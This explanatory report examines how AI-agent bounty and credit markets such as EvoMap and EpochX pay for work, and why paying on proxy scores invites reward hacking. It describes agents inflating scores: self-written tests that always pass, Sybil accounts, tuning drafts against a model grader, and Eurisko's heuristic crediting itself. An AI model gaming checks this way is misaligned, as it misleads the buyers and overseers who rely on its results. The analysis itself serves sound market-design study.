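# Credit and bounty markets among AI agents: paying for work, choosing winners and avoiding rewards for the wrong behaviour

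## How a credit and bounty market among AI agents works

A credit and bounty market among AI agents is an online platform where AI programs post tasks, solve tasks for one another and collect payment. An agent here is an AI system that uses tools over many steps. It can read a request, search for material, write and run code, and submit a result. Each agent has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it, and one operator may run many agents. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), a survey of the field, lists agents as requesters, service providers, evaluators and brokers. It places the most critical risks in admitting agents to the market before work starts and in judging whether the result merits payment after work ends.

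Judging the result is hard because a platform can base payment only on what it can record. The buyer wants a program that no longer crashes, but the platform records a click on an accept button, a grade from a language model, or a line of output reading "tests passed". A proxy score is a measurable number used in place of the result the buyer wants. A verified outcome is a result that has passed a check the paid party doesn't control. A market that pays for proxy scores as though they were verified outcomes encourages agents to produce the scores instead of the outcomes.

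### Credits, tokens and money

A credit is a unit of account that a platform issues and tracks in its own records. On EvoMap, the market with the most published data, agents earn credits by publishing useful work and completing bounties, and spend them on other agents' services. Verified creators can withdraw these earnings as ordinary currency once they pass a minimum, according to EvoMap's *Credits & Billing Explained*. A token is a tradable unit recorded on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers. Some markets pay in stablecoins, tokens whose issuers aim to hold them at the value of a currency such as the dollar. The platform Nookplot charges credits for calls to language models and pays bounties in the stablecoin USDC.

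Whether credits can leave the platform affects how far trouble can spread. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes permeable agent economies, which are open to the human economy, from impermeable ones. An operator who farms credits that cannot leave the platform distorts little beyond the platform's own accounts, but if the credits can be withdrawn, the operator can earn income by farming them.

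### An 80-credit bounty, from posting to payment

A bounty is a payment that a requester promises in advance for the solution to a posted task. For example, a requester might offer 80 credits for a fix to a program that hangs whenever an outside service responds slowly. *Behind EvoMap* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected records of 92,414 EvoMap bounty tasks between 11 February and 30 March 2026. Among resolved bounties that offered credits, the median reward was 80 credits. Only 18% of all the bounties were resolved, so most did not end in payment.

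*EpochX* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most exact account of what happens to the credits. It describes a marketplace where people and agents post and claim tasks on equal terms. When a requester posts a task with bounty *b*, the platform carries out lock(requester, *b*). For a bounty of 80 credits, it takes 80 credits out of the requester's usable balance and holds them in escrow, which means it releases them only when a stated condition is met. The solver needs escrow because the requester is a stranger, possibly another program, and chasing an unpaid 80 credits would cost more than they are worth.

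An agent then claims the task. On EpochX the claimant becomes the lead solver, who may do the work alone or break it up and post the pieces as new tasks with bounties of their own. One limit applies:

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ ≤ *b*

The lead solver could offer 30 credits for tracing the cause of the hang and 20 for writing tests, and keep 30 for the repair, but could not promise 90. This limit stops a chain of subcontracts from creating unfunded debts, but it does not protect the subcontractors. Wang and colleagues count a subtask as economically meaningful only when it contributes to accepted work in the parent task, so good tests attached to a bad repair may earn nothing. EvoMap's *AI Agent Integration Guide* instead sets fixed shares of the bounty, with 5% for the agent that proposes the split, 85% shared among the solvers, and 10% for the agent that merges the pieces.

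Once the solver submits its work, someone has to judge it. The judge may be the requester, a validator (a party paid to check or score the work of others), or a model judge (a language model that grades or ranks submissions). Under *ERC-8183*, a specification for escrowed jobs on the Ethereum blockchain, the client fixes the judge, called the evaluator, when creating the job. After submission, only the evaluator can complete or reject the job, so the client cannot take the money back on its own. However, the specification allows the client to be the evaluator, in which case the solver loses this protection.

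Settlement on EpochX comes down to one condition. Let A(*t*) equal 1 if the result wins acceptance and 0 if it does not. Then:

settle(*t*) = *b* if A(*t*) = 1, and 0 otherwise

Agents earn nothing for effort or near misses. The formula has no term for whether a repair works. A(*t*) records only whether the repair was accepted, so whether the market rewards working repairs depends on how acceptance is decided.

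EpochX's formal rules include no commission, and they leave open where the locked credits go after a refusal. EvoMap's rules cover both points. According to EvoMap's *Bounties*, the platform's guide for users, agents pay no fee to answer, the platform deducts 15% of the bounty as commission, and the credits go to the owner of the winning agent. On 80 credits that makes 12 for the platform and 68 for the operator. If no agent claims the task, or the requester accepts nothing before the deadline, the credits go back to the requester. For a requester who starts with 200 credits, the accounts run like this:

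| Event | Requester's balance | In escrow | Winning operator | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before posting | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Posting | 120 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Acceptance | 120 | 0 | 68 | 12 |
| Or: deadline passes, nothing accepted | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

EpochX's limit would let the lead solver of an 80-credit bounty promise all 80 credits to others. With EvoMap's commission, that solver would receive only 68 credits and still owe 80. A platform that combined the two rules would have to apply the limit to the bounty after commission.

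Refund rules can also leave agents unpaid for finished work. A requester on EvoMap can look through the submissions, accept none, wait for the deadline and get the credits back. Under ERC-8183, anyone can trigger the refund after a job's expiry time, even if finished work is awaiting a verdict, so a provider can lose the whole fee because the evaluator did nothing.

Two completed tasks illustrate how EpochX is used. In one, a requester offered 50 credits for two promotional videos about EpochX. The solver found a video-making skill in the marketplace, adapted it, and delivered a 58-second video, a 30-second video and the source code. The requester approved the work, and the platform paid out the credits. In the other, a requester wanted an academic paper on Japan's national trade union federation, sent back the first draft for thin research and weak charts, and accepted a revision of about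 12,000 words. The rejection is more informative than the approval in the first task because it shows that the requester examined the work before releasing the credits. However, Wang and colleagues chose both cases and acknowledge that their evidence so far consists of cases.

### Earning from work that other agents reuse

A bounty pays once. An asset, meaning a reusable piece of work such as a set of instructions or a code patch that other agents can fetch, may pay many times. On EpochX the creator of a skill receives a reward α for each validated use, and the total after *u* uses is:

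R = α₁ + α₂ + … + α_*u*

If a skill earned a flat 2 credits per use, a rate made up for illustration, it would need 34 uses to earn as much as the 80-credit bounty did after commission, and it would earn nothing if nobody used it.

EvoMap builds its market around such assets and gives them biological names. A Gene is a general recipe for a class of problems. It specifies when to apply the recipe, what the agent must not touch, and which checks must pass afterwards. A Capsule is one worked solution made by following a Gene. Ye and colleagues give an example close to the hanging program above. Under the Gene, an agent that meets a timeout error must inspect the calls that wait on outside services, leave the folder holding the project's version history unchanged, and make sure the project's tests pass. The Capsule contains the patch, which replaces a call that blocks the program with one that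 lets it carry on. It also contains a trigger, which is the exact error trace another agent can use to recognise when the patch fits, and a record of how the patch has performed.

The design's third item is the EvolutionEvent, a log entry that links a Capsule to its Gene and records what changed. Ye and colleagues' snapshot of the public data contained only 95 EvolutionEvents, compared with 792,481 Capsules.

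Agents trade these assets through the Hub, EvoMap's central registry. An agent with a problem searches its own store first and then the Hub, and writes a new solution only if both searches fail. It tests the solution on its own machine with EvoMap's client software, the Evolver, and may then upload it. The Hub rejects uploads that closely resemble existing assets and keeps the rest hidden as candidates until the platform promotes them, which makes them visible to other agents. Promotion depends on a quality score that the Hub computes. Agents earn credits when their assets are promoted and again when others use them, but 98% of the assets in Ye and colleagues' data were never called.

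Validators check assets between upload and promotion. According to EvoMap's *Evolver* (2026), every copy of the client software connected to the Hub also works as a validator unless its operator switches the function off. It fetches a small batch of assigned jobs, runs the checking commands attached to each asset, and reports the outcome. Validators that join the consensus earn credits and reputation. However, the asset's author supplies the commands, so sellers set the tests for their own assets.

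The commercial argument for such a market is that agents otherwise pay repeatedly to solve the same problem. EvoMap, which operates one, estimates the waste at about $10,000 for 100 agents working separately, against a few hundred dollars when they share solutions.

### What changes when the contractors are agents

Most of the rules above resemble those of freelance sites for people, which have long used escrow, ratings and commissions, but the costs are different.

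Entering a contest takes a human designer an afternoon, while an agent uses only some computing, which is cheap but not free. In a forum post that Ye and colleagues paraphrase, one EvoMap operator complained that 99 successful rounds of work had led to only two published assets and wasted a great many tokens (the units of text that model providers bill for, not the blockchain kind). The low cost of entry could bring a flood of submissions, but by the end of March 2026 EvoMap's bounties had received only about 1.3 each on average, or 123,246 in total, according to the same data.

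Copying takes even less effort. According to EvoMap's *What is GEP?*, an agent running on one company's model can adopt a solution published by an agent on another company's model. The platform computes a fingerprint from each asset's content, so an exact copy should have the same fingerprint as the original, but changing one word produces a different one. The guide's sample code also includes the publisher's ID in the calculation, which would give identical text from two publishers different fingerprints. The Hub's similarity check has to catch the copies that fingerprinting misses.

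Identities are cheap as well. Under EvoMap's integration guide a new agent makes up its own random ID and sends one registration message. Ye and colleagues registered fresh agents for an experiment on the quality score, with 30 runs for each setting they tested. Human accounts take a little more trouble, since EvoMap's *Platform Overview* asks for an invite code and a confirmed email address, but one account can hold several agents. When one operator presents several accounts as separate participants, they are fake identities, and computer scientists call the tactic a Sybil attack. Such accounts can vote for each other's work or fetch each other's assets. One countermeasure is a stake, a deposit that its owner loses if caught breaking the rules. (EvoMap also uses the word "staking" for something else, putting credits on an agent in return for a share of its future revenue.)

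Each resolved EvoMap bounty has a single winner, which makes it winner-take-all if the other agents get nothing. During the period Ye and colleagues studied, the choice depended on a weighted mix of an evaluation by Google's Gemini model, the platform's quality score, the agent's execution history and votes. Anyone can buy access to Gemini, so even an operator who does not know EvoMap's exact instructions to it can test drafts on the same model and revise them until the grade rises. Taken far enough, this becomes reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded.

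### Markets operating in 2026

A platform's own figures can make its market look busier than it is. On 20 February 2026, the homepage of RentAHuman, where agents hire people for errands in the physical world, advertised 12,049 total bounties. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) reports that a query of the platform's public records that same day returned 303 active ones. The homepage probably counted every worker's place on every bounty the site had ever carried, but anyone who took its total for current demand would have overestimated demand by a factor of about 40. RentAHuman has since advertised 787,000 profiles, which is also its own count and doesn't measure how many people have found work there.

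Agentverse, a platform for finding and connecting agents, had a payment system and a basic marketplace by June 2026. According to *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026), buyers could see star ratings and interaction counts, but the platform could not enforce service guarantees and had no mechanism for price discovery.

The cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched its agent marketplace, OKX AI, in beta on 30 June 2026. The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026) reports that builders list agents with their services and prices, and agents post tasks. Agents are paid in the stablecoins USDT or USDG. Standardised services charge per call, while complex jobs use escrow, which an earlier OKX page, *Agents can now do real business, not just make payments*, listed as "coming soon". Each agent keeps one identity and builds its reputation across both kinds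 of work.

The large numbers around the launch come from OKX itself. The 150 million users are customers of the whole company, not agents in the marketplace. OKX's chief marketing officer forecast that commerce by agents could reach a trillion dollars within five years, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). The marketplace's closed beta had 50 service providers, according to The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact*.

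## Deciding what earns payment: activity, a score or a verified outcome

Anyone setting up an agent marketplace has to choose the event that releases payment. In the earlier example of the repair to a hanging program, the marketplace could give the author credits when the repair is uploaded, when it passes an automatic check, or each time another agent downloads it. It could also wait until another agent has applied the repair, the requester has accepted it, or the program has run for a month without hanging. The early events are easy to record, but they give the buyer little evidence of whether the repair works.

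### Six events that can trigger payment

The waiting times below are rough, and the costs of faking assume that one operator can open several accounts.

| Trigger | Cost to observe | Cost to fake | Wait for payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing | Almost none: the platform logs the upload | The price of generating some text | None |
| Passing a gate | Computing time for an automatic check | Low if the author writes the check, higher if the platform writes it and hides it | Minutes to hours |
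| Being fetched | Almost none: the platform logs the download | A second account and a short script | Days, or forever |
| Being reused | A report from the agent that used the asset | A second account that sends false reports | Days to months, or forever |
| Acceptance by the requester | The requester's time, or a judge's fee | Fooling a careless judge, or posting the task oneself and losing the commission | Hours to days |
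| Working later in use | Monitoring, and a way to trace the result to the asset | High, unless the seller controls the monitoring | Weeks to months |

Paying for uploads makes the most sense when a market is new and has nothing to sell. In Ye and colleagues' EvoMap data, no agent ever called 98% of the assets, so a flat reward per upload would have gone almost entirely to unused assets.

A gate is an automatic check that an asset must pass, such as a set of tests or a minimum score. Its value depends on who writes it. If the asset's author supplies the test, as on EvoMap, the easiest way to pass is to submit a command that always reports success.

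A fetch shows only that an asset looked relevant. An agent might download five repairs, try two and keep one, and all five authors would earn the fetch reward. Paying for reuse rewards only the repair the agent kept. However, unless the platform runs the code itself, it has to rely on the agent's report, and the agent may belong to the repair's author.

Acceptance differs from uploads and downloads because the requester spends credits on it. Suppose an operator posts an 80-credit bounty from one account and answers it from another. After EvoMap's 15% commission, the operator gets back 68 credits and loses 12. This is profitable only if the accepted answer brings in more than 12 credits elsewhere, for example by improving a reputation that attracts other business. Faking an upload or a download has no such cost, because the platform issues new credits for it instead of taking them from a buyer.

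Success in later use is closest to what the buyer wants, but it is hard to attribute to one seller's work. The program might hang again because the outside service changed, or run smoothly because traffic fell.

A pass on a hidden test that the platform runs itself may be harder to fake than a download count, even though payment for it comes sooner, so the table isn't strictly ordered by how hard each measure is to fake.

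### Why effort moves to what the market measures

In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr described the basic mistake as rewarding A while hoping for B. One of his examples was universities, which hope for good teaching but reward research.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) begin *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* with a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Both could be right, because incentive pay encourages work and also affects how people divide their attention between tasks.

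Their model gives a rule for how strongly to reward the measured task when nobody can measure the other one. If the measure has no random error, the best pay rate is:

*a* = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × *d*

Here *B*₁ is the value of a little more measured work, *B*₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work, and *d* is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. Suppose a unit of effort on passing tests is worth 10 credits to a buyer, and a unit of effort on making the code readable is worth 8. If each unit spent on tests takes half a unit away from readability, the best rate is 10 − (0.5 × 8) = 6 credits. If it takes away 1.25 units, the best rate is 10 − (1.25 × 8) = 0, even though passing tests has value.

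Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a job with an essential part that nobody can measure. A homeowner can check whether a builder finished on time, but can't write attention to detail into a contract. If careless work makes the job worthless, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus for speed, because any bonus would shift all the builder's attention to speed. The proof assumes that people will do some work without a bonus.

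That assumption is hard to apply to an open agent market. An operator has to pay for computing, and a fixed wage per registered agent would mostly reward registration, which takes one message on EvoMap. The same paper's advice to put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another is more useful here. A requester could post a bounty for stopping the hang, with a test attached, and separately pay an agent it already trusts to make the code readable.

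Even a measure that nobody fakes can misdirect effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to a 1992 model by the economist George Baker in which an imperfect measure leads the worker to put effort into the wrong situations. For example, suppose a market's tests cover half of all bugs, and effort is equally valuable on every bug. The score counts effort double on the covered bugs and ignores it on the others, so it is right on average, but an agent that can tell which bugs are covered will work only on those. If an amount of effort *e* costs *e*²/2, the best pay rate is half of what it would be with an accurate score, and so is the gain from the work.

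### When a higher score can mean a worse result

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy at all. Their setting is reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding its behaviour, and a "policy" is one complete way of behaving. They define a proxy as hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which:

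true reward(π) < true reward(π′), and proxy(π) > proxy(π′)

In other words, there is at least one change in behaviour that raises the score and makes the real result worse.

They illustrate this with a robot cleaning a three-room house, where each room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the robot can never get a higher score by cleaning a set of rooms that is worth less to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot scores 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although those two are worth 2 to the owner. When the counted rooms are all worth the same, the proxy can safely leave out other rooms as long as together they are worth no more than one counted room.

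A market designer could apply this to a checklist. If a repair must stop the hang, pass the old tests and keep the log readable, and all three matter equally, checking two of them is enough. But the robot can only clean a room or leave it alone, while an agent that writes code can also delete the customer's data, which may do far more harm than failing any item on the list.

If an agent can follow any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, only two kinds of proxy are unhackable. One ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, and the other gives every policy the same score. This is because rewards add up and an agent can mix good and bad behaviour in any proportion, so if two scoring rules weigh a trade-off even slightly differently, they will rank some pair of mixtures in opposite orders. But if the agent must choose from a finite list of policies, there is always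 some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must limit either the available policies or the amount of optimisation. In a market, that could mean accepting only patches that change one named file, or limiting how many times an agent may resubmit after seeing its score.

But a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked. The definition counts every possible pair of policies, including some that no agent is likely to find. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which optimising deliberately flawed proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. They also describe training runs in which the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A pilot that goes well for a month is therefore weak evidence that a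 payment rule is safe.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition of reward hacking that is easier to use in practice. Reward hacking occurs when the optimised policy has a lower true reward than a base policy. A market could use the way agents worked before a new reward was introduced as its base policy. If fewer repairs last a month than before the new reward, the market has a problem, even if scores are high.

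### A model of real and inflated quality

Workers can also put effort into manipulating the measure of their performance. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 passing test answers to students to improve a performance rating. They note that the best pay rate in such cases balances the effort wasted on manipulation against the real work the pay encourages.

A small model puts numbers on the balance. An agent chooses an amount of real quality *q*, which costs it *q*²/2, and an amount of inflation *m*, which costs it *k* × *m*²/2. Inflation is anything that raises the score without helping the buyer, and a low *k* means that it is cheap. The platform sees only the total and pays *w* credits per point, so the agent's profit is:

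*w*(*q* + *m*) − *q*²/2 − *k* × *m*²/2

The agent adds quality until one more unit would cost as much as it earns, and does the same with inflation. This gives:

*q* = *w* and *m* = *w*/*k*

At a pay rate of 1 and with *k* = 0.25, the agent produces 1 unit of real quality and 4 units of inflation, for a score of 5. A rival that did the same real work without inflation would score 1.

To find the best pay rate, suppose that a unit of real quality is worth 1 credit to the buyer and that inflation is worth nothing. The payment only moves credits between the two sides, so their joint gain is the value of the real quality minus the cost of all the agent's effort:

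*G* = *w* − *w*²/2 − *w*²/(2*k*)

The gain is largest at *w* = *k*/(1 + *k*). The best rate is 1 if inflation is impossible, but only 0.2 at *k* = 0.25. For a buyer that cares only about its own profit and pays no fixed fee, the best rate falls by the same proportion, from 0.5 to 0.1.

| Cost of inflation, *k* | Real share of the score | Best pay rate | Joint gain at the best rate | Joint gain at a rate of 1 |
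|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.2 | 0.10 | −1.50 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.375 |
| Inflation impossible | 100% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In this model, a platform that cuts its rewards to reduce spam also reduces the waste, but the share of the score that is inflation stays the same. With *k* = 0.25, that share is four-fifths at every pay rate. Only a higher *k* lowers it, which in practice means a check that is harder to fool.

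The model's weakest assumption is probably that *k* is fixed. Once one operator finds a way to fool a check, others can copy it for almost nothing, so *k* may drop suddenly after holding steady for months. A pay rate that suited the old value would then be far too high.

### Two early programs with their own credit systems

Programs were inflating their own scores long before agent markets existed. In *EURISKO* (1983), the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described a program that searched for new concepts and heuristics, or rules of thumb, in fields such as mathematics and chip design. Each concept or heuristic had a number called Worth, from 0 to 1,000, which reflected how useful it had been and helped determine which rules the program ran.

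One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a new conjecture had a high Worth. Lenat was excited, but at first he could not understand what made H59 so good.

In the model's terms, *k* was close to zero, because writing a name in a record takes almost no effort. The problem was hard to fix because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code and could have modified any safeguard placed there. Lenat finally protected a small part of the code so that the rest of the system could not change it. A market has the same weakness if sellers can write to the records that determine their pay, for example by listing themselves as contributors to a popular asset.

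Eurisko also won a 1981 national tournament for designing fleets of fictional warships, largely by finding loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on the crew cut its size to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet that used new loopholes. This cheated nobody, since the goal was to win the tournament, but if a market fixes its scoring rules one exploit at a time, agents are likely to keep finding new exploits.

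*Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) proposes a system, the Hayek Machine, in which H59's trick would have earned nothing. Each agent is a small program with its own money. Agents bid for control of a problem, and the winner pays the current owner, makes some moves, then sells the problem at the next auction. When the problem is solved, the last owner collects a reward from outside the system.

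Suppose an agent buys a half-solved problem for 40, improves it and sells it for 60, making a profit of 20. If the buyer finishes the job and collects a reward of 100, it makes a profit of 40. An agent that makes the problem worse will probably have to sell it for less than it paid.

Two rules make this work. Money is conserved, so everything an agent earns comes from another agent or from the outside reward. Property rights are strict, so only the current owner receives the sale price or the reward, and other agents can't claim a share by adding their names afterwards.

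Baum and Durdanovic (2001), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, tested a system of this kind on Blocks World, a standard puzzle about rearranging blocks into a target stack. Starting from random computer code, their economy learned to solve almost all random problems with target stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods solved stacks of at most 8. This is strong evidence that the whole system worked, but comparing it with other methods can't show how much each of the two rules contributed.

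Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. In *Economy of Minds*, all the agents run on the same model but have different prompts, and each has a bid and a store of wealth. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* lists mathematics, finance and computer hardware design among the areas where researchers have used the system.

An escrowed bounty follows Baum's first rule because it only transfers credits the requester already had. A platform that issues new credits for uploads or downloads breaks that rule. But conserving credits can't correct a bad reward from outside the market. In Blocks World the stack either matches the target or it doesn't, whereas a bounty market depends on the judgment of the requester, who may accept a broken repair.

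### When a weak signal is still worth paying for

Paying only for verified outcomes is difficult because some outcomes never become visible and others take months to appear. A security repair succeeds if no one exploits the flaw, but perhaps no one would have exploited it anyway. With slow outcomes, the operator has to cover the computing costs in the meantime.

Outcomes also depend on luck. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a measure with random error calls for weaker incentives if the worker dislikes risk. With the same cost of quality as above, and quality again worth 1 credit per unit, the best pay rate is:

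*w* = 1/(1 + *r* × σ²)

Here *r* measures the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the error. If *r* × σ² equals 4, the best rate (0.2) and the joint gain are both the same as for the score with *k* = 0.25. A market that replaced an easily inflated score with an outcome that was harder to inflate but very erratic could therefore be no better off. Large operators would mind the luck less, since good and bad results average out over thousands of jobs.

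Paying on a poor proxy can still be better than not paying at all. Suppose a job would produce a joint gain of 50 credits if inflation were impossible. According to the table, a score with *k* = 0.25 produces a gain of 10 credits at the right pay rate, compared with nothing if there is no payment and the agent does no unpaid work. A better check that raised *k* to 4 would increase the gain to 40 credits. It would be worth buying if it cost less than 30 credits per job, but at 35 credits it would leave both sides worse off than the poor proxy did.

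Markets can also combine signals. A platform could pay 40 of the winner's 68 credits on acceptance and the other 28 after the program had run for a month. The solver could then cover its computing costs early, and a repair that only looked good would earn less.

A requester can also combine an automatic test with their own judgement. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, found that objective and subjective measures can strengthen each other. A more accurate objective measure makes the relationship between a firm and its worker more valuable, so the firm has less reason to break its promise to reward good work that only it can judge. In some cases it is then best to put more weight on the subjective judgement. This depends on the two sides expecting to deal with each other again, so it does not apply to a stranger who posts a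 single bounty.

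## Paying for contributed assets

Nobody posts a bounty for most of what a shared library needs, so the platform has to put a price on contributions. It uses a credit schedule, which lists events and the number of credits each one adds to or takes from an account.

Some lines of a schedule create credits (a sign-up gift), some move them between accounts (a purchase), and some remove them (a fee, if the platform deletes the credits it collects). The lines that create credits need the most care, because no buyer loses anything when those lines reward useless work. A designer can test each line by looking for the easiest action that triggers it, since operators will look for it too.

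### EvoMap's schedule

Ye and colleagues list the amounts that EvoMap paid at the time of their study. Several versions of EvoMap's guide for agents have circulated, with different amounts. They include Open Skill Index's *Learn-skills.dev evomap*, copied in April 2026, and ClawHub's *EvoMap A2A Protocol*, copied in June 2026. Either copy may already have been out of date at that time.

| Event | As studied, February–March 2026 | April 2026 copy | June 2026 copy |
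|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | 200 | 500 | 200, once a person claims the agent |
| Promotion of an asset | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Validation report | 10–30 | 10–30 | 10–30 |
| Call to an asset | 0–12, depending on its score | 5 | 5 |
| Referral of a new agent | Not listed | 50, plus 100 for the newcomer | 50, plus 100 for the newcomer |

Under the schedule studied, an asset with a quality score of 20 or less earns nothing per call. Scores of 21 to 40 earn 2 credits, 41 to 60 earn 5, 61 to 80 earn 8, and scores above 80 earn 12. About three-quarters of promoted Capsules scored roughly 40 or less, so the usual rate was 2 credits, and one promotion earned the same as ten calls. A promotion is worth 20 calls in the April copy and four in the June copy.

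An operator who only wanted to collect credits from the schedule would open accounts, publish whatever reaches the score needed for promotion, file validation reports and recruit more agents. Under the June copy's limit of 50 referrals, an operator that referred 50 of its own agents would collect 7,500 credits across all its accounts. Only the payment for calls depends on another agent wanting the asset, and even that rate rises with a score based largely on figures authors report about their own work.

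### What an unused asset earns

Publishing costs something too. According to EvoMap's *Reputation System*, in a version from April 2026, an average agent pays 2 credits to publish. An agent with an excellent record pays 1 credit and one with a poor record pays up to 6. In Ye and colleagues' data the platform promoted 75% of assets, so an asset that nobody ever uses earns its author, on average:

0.75 × 20 − 2 = 13 credits

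The author breaks even when the platform promotes only one asset in ten. Under the April copy's reward of 100 credits, the same unused asset would earn 73 credits.

These figures leave out the cost of computing, and whether 13 credits cover it depends on what a credit is worth to the operator. Ye and colleagues paraphrase a post by one EvoMap user who doubted that many people would take part if points were just points. At least some operators thought the effort worthwhile, since another user explained that farming points took two AIs, one to claim tasks and generate content and one to review and publish it.

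The publishing cost does little to stop this, because it depends on an agent's promotion rate and average score over the previous 30 days, so an agent whose assets are all promoted but never used can qualify for the discount. The rules are much harsher on agents with a reputation below 30 out of 100, whose credit income halves. If such an agent also pays 6 credits to publish, it needs a promotion rate of 60% to break even. But its operator can avoid the halved income by registering a new agent, which starts with a reputation of 50.

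Publishing in volume also raises reputation. If nobody has used an agent's assets, EvoMap's formula reduces to:

reputation = 50 + (25*P* + 13*G*) × *n*/30 − 20*R*

Here *P* is the share of decided assets that were promoted, *R* is the share rejected, *G* is the average quality score divided by 100, and *n* is the number of assets published, capped at 30. The formula also subtracts points for withdrawn assets and penalties, which are zero here. An agent with 75% of its assets promoted, 25% rejected and an average score of 36, about the median for promoted Capsules, passes a reputation of 65 after 26 publications. EvoMap requires that level for bounties of 10 credits or more. By then the agent has earned about 338 credits from assets nobody wanted.

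EvoMap advises developers to put quality first, saying that 8 promotions from 10 publications are far better than 15 from 30. But its own formula gives an agent with the second record the higher reputation, about 57 against about 54, if both agents have the same average score, none of their assets are used and all unpromoted assets are rejected. The second agent also earns more credits, 240 against 140, when each publication costs 2 credits. It would fall behind on credits only if its own cost rose above 5.3 credits per publication while the first agent's stayed at 2.

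### What agents published and what they used

Ye and colleagues took a full snapshot of EvoMap's public records, which covered about 1.6 million assets and 128,054 agents. They counted a call when an agent selected and downloaded an asset, and a reuse when the agent then applied it successfully. Agents called only 2% of assets, but they reused 97% of the Capsules they called. This suggests that most assets went unused because agents either could not find them or did not need them, rather than because the assets failed after download.

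Both explanations have some support. Users complained about poor search and about outages of the Hub, which one user put at 20 hours a day. Ye and colleagues also used a language model to turn asset summaries into numerical representations, then grouped similar ones into 4,361 topics. The largest topics among called assets concerned optimisation and refinement, while those among uncalled assets mostly concerned content for a single task, which few other agents would want.

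The 98% figure probably overstates how much of the library is permanently useless. Agents published 73% of the assets in the 30 days before the data was collected, and some of those may have found users later.

Within topics, calls went mostly to early assets. Among called assets that belonged to a topic, 92.8% were older than 90% of their remaining neighbours. Ye and colleagues point out that early assets had more time to collect calls. They may also have been better, or agents may have kept choosing assets that other agents had already chosen. A single snapshot can't separate these explanations, but a platform could by showing agents search results in random order for a while.

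Promotion was also concentrated. The top 10% of agents held 82.1% of promoted assets, and only 19% of agents ever had an asset called. It is unclear which agents these percentages cover. Ye and colleagues give an average of 228 assets per agent, but 1.6 million assets divided among 128,054 agents is about 12 each, so the average probably covers only the 5,000 to 7,000 agents that published anything. If the 82.1% figure covers the same group, a few hundred agents held almost a million promoted assets.

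### Did publishing bring in most of the credits?

Ye and colleagues conclude that agents obtained most of their credits by publishing repeatedly and benefiting from the high promotion rate, more than from reuse or bounties. The dataset they describe contains promotions, calls and bounties, but no record of payments. Their own counts allow a rough estimate of each kind of income:

| Source of income | Number of events | Credits |
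|---|---|---|
| Promotions, at 20 credits | 0.6 million if only Capsules earn the reward, 1.2 million if Genes do too | 12–24 million |
| Calls, at 2 credits | 8–21 million | 16–41 million |
| Resolved bounties with credits, at the median of 80 | About 9,000 | 0.7 million |

Agents called 2% of the assets, or about 32,000. Called assets averaged 648 calls each if they belonged to a topic and 247 if they did not. The low end of the estimated range for total calls assumes an average of 247 for all 32,000 assets, and the high end assumes 648. The true total is probably near the low end, because agents called only 0.31% of the assets in the average topic, so most called assets must have been outside the topics.

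On these figures, calls earned about as many credits as promotions, and possibly more. The estimate is uncertain because the 2% is rounded, some called assets earned more than 2 credits per call, and EvoMap may not have paid for every call. Still, the call counts do not support the claim that most credits came from publishing.

The claim holds for most agents, since at least 81% never had an asset called and so could not have earned anything from reuse. Call income went to very few assets. Six promoted Capsules that averaged 3 calls each were at the 99th percentile for calls. If that percentile refers to promoted Capsules, about 6,000 Capsules received nearly all of the calls, an average of roughly 1,300 each. At 2 credits per call, each would have earned about 2,600 credits on average, as much as 200 unused assets combined.

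An operator on EvoMap could therefore earn a small, fairly reliable payment for almost any asset that won promotion, and had a small chance of earning a large income from a popular one. Publishing in bulk brought more of the small payments and more chances of a popular asset.

### Credits created and credits removed

A platform's supply of credits grows when it creates more than it removes. At a 75% promotion rate, EvoMap created an average of 15 credits for each published asset and collected 2, a ratio of 7.5 to 1. The sign-up gift may have added as many again, since 200 credits for each of the 128,054 agents would come to 25.6 million. As of March 2026, EvoMap also gave every account on its free plan 100 credits a month.

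Fetching an asset adds to the total stock of credits only if the author's reward is larger than what the fetching agent pays, because the platform then has to create the difference. If the payment covers the reward, the credits only change hands.

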